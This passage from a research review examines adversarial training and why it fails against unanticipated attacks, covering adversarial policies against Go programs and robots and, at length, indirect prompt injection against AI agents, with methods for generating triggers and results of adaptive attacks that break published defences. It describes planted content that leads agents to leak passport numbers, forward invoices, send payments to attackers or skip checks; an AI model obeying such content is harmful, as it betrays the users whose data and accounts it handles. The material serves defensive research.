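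A greater doubt is whether Nie and colleagues' attacks were strong enough. An attacker needs gradients through the whole cleaning process, which is long and random. They computed these gradients with a memory-saving method and averaged them over 20 random runs. But when they used a deterministic version of the cleaning process on a different network, accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly. The randomness may remove perturbations more thoroughly, or it may make good attacks harder to find. In the second case, a better attack would lower the reported accuracy, as happened to most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined in 2018. The 2022 figures are therefore best read as accuracy against the particular attacks tested.

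DiffPure also depends on some knowledge of the attack, though much less than adversarial training does. The best amount of noise differed between attacks, and warping needed twice the diffusion time of $L_\infty$ changes. Nie and colleagues used one compromise setting to compare attacks, so the method didn't require identifying the attack, but a developer still has to choose that setting with some range of attacks in mind. Cleaning also takes too long for tasks that need an immediate answer. Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Their comparison leaves out recolouring, the attack against which Laidlaw's $L_\infty$-trained network had kept 54.5% accuracy without training on it.

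## Game-playing and control agents beaten by new opponents

A developer defending an image classifier or an email assistant can fail by leaving something out of the attack space. That can't happen in a board game, because the rules define every legal move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. An attacker playing against a Go program can only place a stone or pass, wants to win, and succeeds by having the higher score at the end. The rules therefore settle four of the five things a developer must settle before adversarial training, and the developer only has to decide how much effort to put into searching for attacks.

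Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to search exhaustively. A developer can therefore know the whole attack space without knowing which attacks in it work.

Go programs usually learn by playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. This resembles adversarial training, because each copy tries to beat the other. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy, so no opponent could exploit the resulting strategy. Real programs lack this guarantee, and researchers have tested them by training opponents to look for weaknesses.

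### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent play badly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such strategies against simulated robots. They froze the victim's weights and gave the attacker access only to the victim's actions. With the victim frozen, the two-player game becomes a problem for one player:

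$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the game, $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action, and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action, drawn from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to search by trial and error for actions that win. The attacker received a positive reward for winning a match and a negative one for losing or drawing.

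Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attacking blocker collapsed into a contorted heap and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for an ordinary one.

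Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, which suggests the attack worked through what the runner observed, although it did much worse than before against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of matches, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall. The blocker's behaviour had to be optimised to defeat the runner, just as FGSM perturbations are optimised to fool an image classifier and do more damage than random noise.

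The attack was less effective in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker beat two other victims less often than ordinary opponents did.

To defend the runner, Gleave and colleagues retrained it against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both opponents kept most of that skill, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of matches, about ten points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner.

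These attackers won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because retraining seemed to have protected the runner against attacks that only confuse it. They suggested that training against many more attackers might protect it further.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor play in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from those proposals. Researchers measure this search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than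 the best human players.

Their attacker also looked ahead, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network but not seeing its weights. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the attacker trained first against early versions of the program and moved to stronger ones as its own play improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a new attacker trained against the patched program found an entirely different weakness.

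This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. This attacker needed about 14% as much training as KataGo, more than the first attacker did.

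Human amateurs easily beat the ring attacker, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo, not from playing Go well. The weakness isn't limited to one exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

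In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected Go to favour the defender because the programs play far better than people, the attacker has few possible moves each turn, and players can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. They tested three defences, first against existing attackers and then against new ones trained to beat the defended programs. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the defended program's visits per move in brackets.

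| Defence | Existing attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | 0% for the original ring attacker | 91% (512) and 65% (4,096) against the December 2023 version; 56% (65,536) against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% for the attacker just trained on (256) | 81% (512); 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 2.5% for the original ring attacker (512) | 78% (65,536) |

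KataGo's developer had started the first defence in December 2022 by beginning 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other rings that worked. Wang and colleagues continued training their attacker against a version from May 2023, and the attacker's win rate recovered from almost zero to 47% at 4,096 visits.

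The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much of this training, yet Tseng and colleagues trained a ring attacker that won 65% of games at the same search level. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under those rules, and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

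In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another ring attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, they automated this exchange. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program learned to beat each attacker and continued to resist earlier ones, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the final program at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the final program.

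All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People found these rings about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one kind didn't reliably prepare KataGo for the next. Its developer had identified ring attacks as a family by late 2022, and an algorithm could search for members of that family, so identifying the threat in advance was not enough for the defence to work.

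A weak attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. Three intermediate versions of the program seemed to resist their own attackers unusually well, yet the ninth attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a similar problem in humanoid robots. If attacker and robot train together with exactly opposite rewards, the attacker may stop improving and the robot overfits to it. The paper's method instead gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail. Attackers trained alongside language-model agents could have the same problem.

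The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional architecture caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that it learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Even with twice that amount of search, it lost 78% of games to a ring attacker trained against it.

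*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a program that combines the two architectures. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handles ring positions better but remains vulnerable. They consider self-play a more likely cause than the architecture. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely have a blind spot exploited, because its opponent has the same one.

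The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, the separate attacker that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high search levels. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if developers could find a wide enough variety of attacks with little computation. They also note that in their threat model the attacker can practise against a program that never changes, so a defence that keeps updating while under attack might do better.

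### The same pattern outside Go

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adversarial training on a decoder, a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. The training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered the decoder's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks at the decoder's main weak point fell by 96%. A retrained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

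*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to systems with more than two parties. In its tests, simple retraining gave inadequate protection even when the victim foresaw the attack and knew how many adversarial agents there were. A more specialised defence, PATROL, can stop the attack when one victim faces one adversary in a zero-sum game, but it also assumes prior knowledge, so the defender must still identify the threat in advance.

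### Agents that specialise in one attack strength

An agent can fail against a familiar attack even when only its strength changes. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Their attacker doesn't play against the robot. It alters the robot's observations, such as its readings of its own movements:

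$$x'=x-\eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

Here $x$ is the true observation, $\eta$ is the strength of the attack, and $g$ is the gradient of the robot's predicted future reward with respect to the observation. The formula moves the observation in the direction that should lead to the worst action.

Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength became "specialized". They withstood attacks of that strength, but their robustness didn't carry over well to much stronger or much weaker ones. The poor robustness to weaker attacks is surprising, because a limit of $\eta$ normally includes every smaller change. The likely reason is that smaller changes, though permitted, never appeared in training, since this attack always uses its full strength.

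Choosing the strength at random during training gave robustness over a wider range. Schott and colleagues did better still by adjusting the strength to the robot's situation. An agent crossing a narrow bridge can't learn anything if the attack makes crossing impossible, but the same attack may be useful practice in an open field. Their method therefore looks for attacks that satisfy

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

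where each $Q$ is the total reward that the best possible agent could still expect under the attack, under the worst allowed attack, and under no attack. With $\alpha=0.6$, 60% of the difference between the worst and normal cases stays within reach. In practice they estimate these values from a slowly updated copy of the agent. The resulting agent earned more reward than the fixed-strength and random-strength agents at every strength shown, and also without an attack. The main results come from this one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting and attacks on observations only.

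The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits adversarial training with "improving resilience against unknown attacks", a claim that is hard to reconcile with specialisation. It first cites *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) and describes the agents in that paper as resistant to perturbations of varying intensity. Kos and Song called their results preliminary. They retrained agents that play the video game Pong, using either random noise or FGSM changes to the screen, and tested them against FGSM.

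Retraining on noise made the Pong agents more resistant to FGSM, so it gave them some protection against an attack left out of training. Noise had barely helped the digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues tested. But noise and FGSM both make small changes to the same pixels, so the result is little evidence of how the agents would handle an opponent that invents a new strategy.

The rest of the survey's evidence is no broader. Its table lists seven adversarial-training defences and gives the particular kind of attack each one is effective against. Five of the seven entries concern altered observations. Later, Wu and colleagues write that adversarial training often fails to generalise to "unseen or mutated attacks". This is compatible with the survey's earlier statement about "unknown" attacks only if "unknown" means new examples of a familiar attack. KataGo had that kind of resilience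 after training on ring positions. It stopped losing to the original attacker but still lost to attackers that used different rings.

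## Listing the threats to an AI agent before training

Before generating any training examples, the developer of an agent that reads a person's messages and operates their computer has to list what attackers could do, because no set of rules defines every possible attack as the rules of Go do. The list must cover where untrusted content enters, which data and actions an attack could affect, what an attacker would want, and whether an attack could take several steps.

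### Where untrusted content comes in

An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection needs no access to the conversation between the user and the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that they only have to place content somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email, a document, a database record or the data that another program returns. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, adds group chats, local files, software repositories and executable programs. Some of these sources are easy to overlook, such as the documentation in a repository that a developer thinks of as code. The survey describes a vulnerability in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, where text in a project's documentation or metadata could make the agent run any command the attacker chose.

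A computer-using agent also reads the screen, so anything displayed there could carry an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, eight of them for agents that work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In those eight, the attack text appeared in sidebars, advertisements and other places that an outsider might control. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier attack on computer-using agents that used pop-up windows. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds instructions hidden in images or audio, messages from another agent that an attacker has already compromised, and false tool descriptions sent through the protocols that connect agents to tools.

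The agent's own memory belongs on the list too. Chen and colleagues describe memory injection, in which an attacker plants a false record that the agent retrieves during a later task. If the email assistant also browses the web, pays bills and works with other agents, its developer's list might start like this:

| Point of entry | What an attacker might plant | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Email or calendar invitation | An order to forward invoices | Private documents leave the account |
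| Web page, advertisement or pop-up | A fake "continue" button | The agent enters a password on a phishing site |
| Shared file | Hidden text posing as company policy | The agent deletes or alters files |
| Result returned by a tool | A false account number for a supplier | A payment goes to the attacker |
| Message from another agent | A claim that a manager has approved a request | The agent skips a required check |
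| Stored memory | A note that a stranger is a trusted colleague | The agent obeys the stranger's later emails |

As the false account number shows, the planted content doesn't have to be an order.

The position of the text within a source can matter as well. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command-line terminal, includes 56 attack templates. Fifty add the attack to the end of existing content, five put it at the beginning, and one replaces the content. None inserts it in the middle, although the software supports this. An agent trained on these templates might learn to distrust little beyond the last lines of a document.

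### Goals, context and attacks in several steps

An attacker's goals depend on what the agent can do. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists stealing data, bypassing compliance checks, gaining extra privileges and corrupting the results one agent passes to another. In one *LivePI* attack, an email presents the theft of an email summary as an approved workflow. In another, a group chat message asks the agent to send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. Chen and colleagues also include sabotage, such as damaging important files or stopping essential processes. A developer can list the worst use of each of the agent's tools, but some of the worst outcomes need two tools together, such as one that reads private files and one that sends messages.

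The list should also cover attackers who know the user's exact task, including details such as file names and recipients' addresses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats these attackers separately from those who must write a text that works for any task.

The same text can also be an attack during one task and a legitimate request during another, as when the user asks the assistant to do what a colleague's email says. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that prompt injection is a family of attacks whose properties depend on the injected text, the user's authorised task and the surrounding system. The paper classifies injections along nine dimensions and finds that existing benchmarks test only a handful of attack properties, leaving whole classes untested. A list of suspicious phrases is therefore of little use for training. The developer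 needs examples that pair content with a task, including some in which the agent should comply.

Attacks that take several steps add to the list. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested a system of six agents and found that attacks passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time. One such attack persuades the coordinating agent to send sensitive work to a coding agent that has no compliance checks. The coding agent then receives what looks like an ordinary assignment. The public competition gave attackers and agents one turn each, so it didn't test attacks that adapt to the agent's replies.

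The number of possible threats grows quickly, even in a rough count that ignores how each attack is worded. *LivePI* names seven kinds of entry point and *INFUSE* defines five objectives for the attacker, which gives 35 combinations. If an attack can use two entry points in succession, there are 245.

### Why language has no small perturbation set

With images, a limit on pixel changes helps keep the original label correct. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a model that answers "dog" is right, so the attack has failed.

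In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt says, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any original prompt. They reach a similar conclusion about prompt injections, since an attacker can write any text, hide an order inside harmless material or steer the agent gradually over several exchanges. They repeated the argument in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026).

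Counting changed words doesn't give a useful definition of which attacks to train against. An order to forward invoices is the same attack in French, even though every word is different. Deleting "not" from "do not forward the invoices" changes only one word, but it turns a harmless reminder into an attack. A low limit on changed words would exclude the French version, and a limit high enough to include it would also include almost any other text.

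That larger set is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{175}$ possible texts of 35 tokens, more than the $10^{172}$ positions in Go. Gradients are also a poor guide for searching these texts. Rando and colleagues report that automated methods tend to produce gibberish and that people still found stronger attacks by hand, using invented personas, long conversations and social engineering. Adversarial training on images relied on an algorithm to find attacks at least as damaging as those a person could find. Without such an algorithm, Rando and colleagues write, developers train mainly on known attacks.

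Researchers could still study a smaller problem, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour well-defined problems like this because researchers can measure progress on them. But the email assistant's developer would learn little from such work about attacks by a stranger who isn't bound by the limit.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Training also needs a way to recognise failure, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers first checked whether jailbreaks had worked by searching the model's output for particular phrases, then mostly switched to using language models as judges. Attacks can fool these judges, and Rando and colleagues describe other problems. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also get a nearly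 perfect score while letting through whatever the judge misses.

People can have trouble judging outputs too, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some outputs also break the developer's rules without teaching the user anything, as when a user asks a model to repeat a dangerous text that the user has just supplied.

Some researchers think jailbreaks are an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must still label a cat correctly. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what a model must never output or to check that it never does.

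The success of a prompt injection is often easier to determine, because a program can check for a specific action such as sending an email. The developer still has to decide which emails the user would have wanted, but can do so beforehand if the scenario is narrow. Google DeepMind used such scenarios to train Gemini 2.5.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues first built scenarios in which the model has a set of tools and an invented conversation history containing private information, such as a passport number. The user asks for something ordinary, like a summary of the latest email. The retrieved email contains a trigger, which is text meant to make the model call a function that sends the private information to the attacker. For training, they varied the tools, conversations and kinds of private data so that the model wouldn't learn a defence tied to one situation.

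They generated the triggers with their own attack tools:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose triggers and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the target model will make the attacker's function call.
- Beam Search starts with a plain request for the data and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that raise the same probability.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only the target's output. Shi and colleagues adapted it from a jailbreak method and scored each attempt by how many edits separated the output from the desired function call.

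TAP scores outputs by counting edits because a success-or-failure check gives the search no guidance until an attack works. Although it fails, an output that calls the right function but leaves out the passport number is closer to success than a polite summary, and the edit count captures that difference.

In every setting, at least one of the three attacks found a trigger that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to create. The researchers then used a fourth tool, Linear Generation, which had a language model rewrite successful triggers for new situations and in new styles. This produced many thousands of triggers for the training data.

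Shi and colleagues also needed a safe response to each successful attack, so they ran the model again with an added warning against revealing private information and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Another model, which could not see the attacker's text, then compared each response with the user's request and filtered out any that had followed the planted order. The remaining responses ignored the order and completed the user's task. Because the model being trained had written them itself, training on them was less likely to disturb its other behaviour.

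Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which didn't need prepared responses. They included the email function in the training data and held out the calendar function, so the test was close to the email assistant's situation, with a model trained on malicious emails and then tested on a malicious calendar event.

### Results on email and calendar

The following table gives the attack success rate of the best trigger each method found and the number of model queries needed to find it. All results are for stealing passport numbers with plain-text triggers, and both models are the smaller Flash versions. The researchers ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 instead of reusing the old triggers.

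| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 (%) | Queries | Gemini 2.5 (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 2,700 | 53.6 | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 540 | 40.8 | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 12,519 | 4.2 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 4,320 | 94.6 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 16,740 | 59.6 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 125,188 | 0 | Did not succeed |

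Shi and colleagues report that training reduced attack success rates by an average of about 47 percentage points. The average is almost the same for email and calendar, but the training was much less effective on the calendar, the new tool, against TAP, the strongest attack on both. TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on email but only from 100% to 94.6% on the calendar. A large gain against Beam Search raises the calendar average, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can choose TAP instead.

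Beam Search leaves random tokens at the end of its trigger, whereas TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary language. One possible explanation is that the model learned to distrust odd-looking text wherever it appeared, but learned less about orders that read like normal correspondence. The zero could also mean that the search failed to find an attack that exists. The researchers suspected such a failure in their tests of other defences, where old triggers sometimes worked better than newly optimised ones.

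The calendar test used a new tool but no new attack methods, since TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search had all supplied attacks for the training data. A different method of writing triggers might work better or worse, and Shi and colleagues call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides its adversarial training. It is more capable, and the researchers had found across successive Gemini versions that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They think this probably contributed to the smaller gains against TAP and Actor-Critic, in which case adversarial training helped more than the table shows. But other changes to the model might also have helped it resist attacks. The comparison doesn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial examples, which would be needed to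 separate these effects.

The training doesn't seem to have made the model worse in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on the LMArena leaderboard at launch, on a par with other leading models. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that adversarial training always reduces usefulness. But a general leaderboard score is weak evidence of whether the model now ignores legitimate requests in emails when the user wants it to act on them.

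### How old attacks overstated the gain

Before running new attacks, Shi and colleagues tried triggers they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. This static attack set had 1,799 prompts and covered all three kinds of private data they studied (passport numbers, social security numbers and password reset tokens) and five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

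The average success rate of the new attacks in the table fell from about 89% to 42%, but the best attack on the calendar still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The gap between 18% and 42% isn't an exact measure of how much the old triggers missed, because the two tests cover different tools and data. Still, the researchers warn that without new attacks, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The static test had included unfamiliar tools, but new tools alone don't make a test demanding if the triggers were written for a different model.

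The new attacks were also narrow. Each tried to make the model issue one extra function call, and nearly all the tests used text. The tests left out most of the threats to a computer-using agent, including pop-ups in screenshots, poisoned memory and attacks that chain several actions. Shi and colleagues say listing every possible attack is intractable and recommend combining adversarial training with other protections. For example, adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%.

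### Starting from harms instead of attack texts

AutoSafe, the scenario generator that Zhou and colleagues built, avoids the need to collect attack texts by starting with the harm. Its threat model has three parts: a harmful outcome, an unsafe action that causes it, and a situation that leads the agent to take that action. With the outcomes and tools fixed, the system looks for the situation. In simplified form, it is trying to solve

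$$\max_{u,\,\omega}\;\Pr_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u,\,\omega)}\big[a\text{ is unsafe}\big],$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $\omega$ is what the tools have returned so far, and $a$ is the next action of the agent $\pi_\theta$. This resembles the inner maximum in adversarial training for images, except that nothing limits $u$ and $\omega$ to small changes.

In one example, the agent has a terminal as its main tool and Twitter as an additional one. The user asks it to post the contents of a file called tweets.txt. That request is dangerous only if the file contains private or biased material, so the simulator has to generate a file that does. In practice, the system keeps any simulated run in which the agent does something unsafe, rather than searching for the worst situation. This is closer to sampling than to the repeated optimisation in TAP.

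Sampling makes the method cheap. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 500 user instructions for training, and each unsafe example took about a minute and cost around 10 cents. They estimate that a skilled person would need about 18 minutes to write one, which would cost $6 or more at the wages they quote of $20 to $25 an hour.

Besides the 50 ToolEmu scenarios, the researchers tested the agents on 50 scenarios generated from their own list of harms. On the generated scenarios, the share of safe first actions rose from 12–27% to 62–76%, depending on the model. The researchers also collected 32 cases by running terminal commands on real systems. On these, the share rose from 28–47% to 59–72%, an average gain of about 29 points, or roughly nine cases. This smaller gain is a reason to be cautious about the results on generated scenarios, although with only 32 cases the difference could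 partly be chance. The agents didn't become safe by doing nothing, since human reviewers found that every retrained model completed at least 72% of its tasks, compared with 30–88% before training.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed two of the ten kinds of harm from the training data and tested the agent on those two. It did 28% better than the untrained agent, and only 2.3% to 3.6% worse than one trained on all ten. The agent had therefore learned some caution that applied to harms missing from its training, which is encouraging for a developer whose list is incomplete. But the same system generated the scenarios for all ten harms, so the missing harms may have arisen in familiar ways, for example because the agent ran a destructive command without checking it first.

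The scoring is another source of doubt, because the tests used the same kind of automatic judge that approved the training actions. The judge's agreement with human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human reviewers reached 0.63 with one another. The judge's score is respectable for such a subjective task, but training could still have taught the agents to take actions that the judge would approve and a person would not. Rando and colleagues warn about a similar overlap between defence and judge. The test scenarios were also fixed in advance, so unlike Gemini 2.5, the retrained agents never faced an attacker searching for their remaining weaknesses.

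## How unanticipated attacks get past trained language models and agents

An attack can get past adversarial training because the training did not cover where the attack enters, what it aims to do, how it persuades the model, how much search went into finding it, or how it is spread over several turns. Successful attacks often involve more than one of these gaps. Developers rarely publish the attacks they train on, so outsiders can seldom tell which gap mattered. The clearest evidence comes from published defences and from developers who deliberately kept some attacks out of training.

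### Defences that trained on known attacks

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacker proposed a text, scored the defended model's response, then kept and revised the most promising attempts. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: following gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, running an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote variations on earlier attempts, and holding a competition in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

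Three of the 12 defences involved training on attacks. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. The test is whether an attacker can make the model print a fixed phrase, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did so in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace and travel tasks for tool-using agents, reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time, but attacks found by evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

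Nasr and colleagues grouped Circuit Breakers with the other two, but *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative to adversarial training, because it acts on the internal activations that lead to harmful output. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about adversarial training than the failures of the other two.

The next table shows results on 80 AgentDojo tasks for four models with no added filter or warning. The search could query the model up to 800 times per task, and the median covers only the tasks where the search succeeded.

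| Model | Fixed attacks (%) | Evolutionary search (%) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 75 | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues measured a 5% attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, slightly above the reported 2%. Llama is the most useful comparison because Meta SecAlign was trained from it. That training used template attacks and no tool calls, yet it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's template attack on tool-using tasks from Llama's 35% to 5%. The protection therefore carried over to tool use, but it almost disappeared once the attacker could search for new wording.

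Nasr and colleagues argue that defences fail because they overfit to small, fixed sets of attacks. In most machine-learning tasks, a model that has learned only the known cases is still partly useful, but an attacker looks for the cases it hasn't learned. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, may show that recomputing attacks during training doesn't help against attacks outside the space that the training searches. It instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the detector fails. Its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective and reported that it caught almost all attacks, including ones from GCG. Nasr and colleagues' attacker got past it by redefining the task. The main model was asked to judge the sentiment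 of messages but instead sorted them into spam and normal mail with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model under the same attack.

### A new point of entry

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that wrote prompt injections for training OpenAI's GPT-5.6. To test the model beyond what it had trained on, OpenAI held out one dataset from every domain, such as web search, and left out coding agents altogether. The held-out material also included the attacker's strongest attacks on familiar tasks. On this material, the model's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% at best. Training therefore gave substantial protection in areas it had not covered, though a large minority of attacks may still have worked on some of the held-out sets. Scoring errors also keep any model from reaching 100% on these tests.

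The success rate of attacks on a model can be low in one setting and high in another. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the interface.

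The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also found differences between settings, but no setting was the weakest for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use, where it worked through screenshots, and 8.9% in tool calling, where it worked through text. Across all 13 models, tool calling was the most vulnerable at 4.8%, followed by computer use at 3.1% and coding at 2.5%. The organisers suggest that the coding rate was low because their transcripts came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, the models did best where the test was most like their training, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

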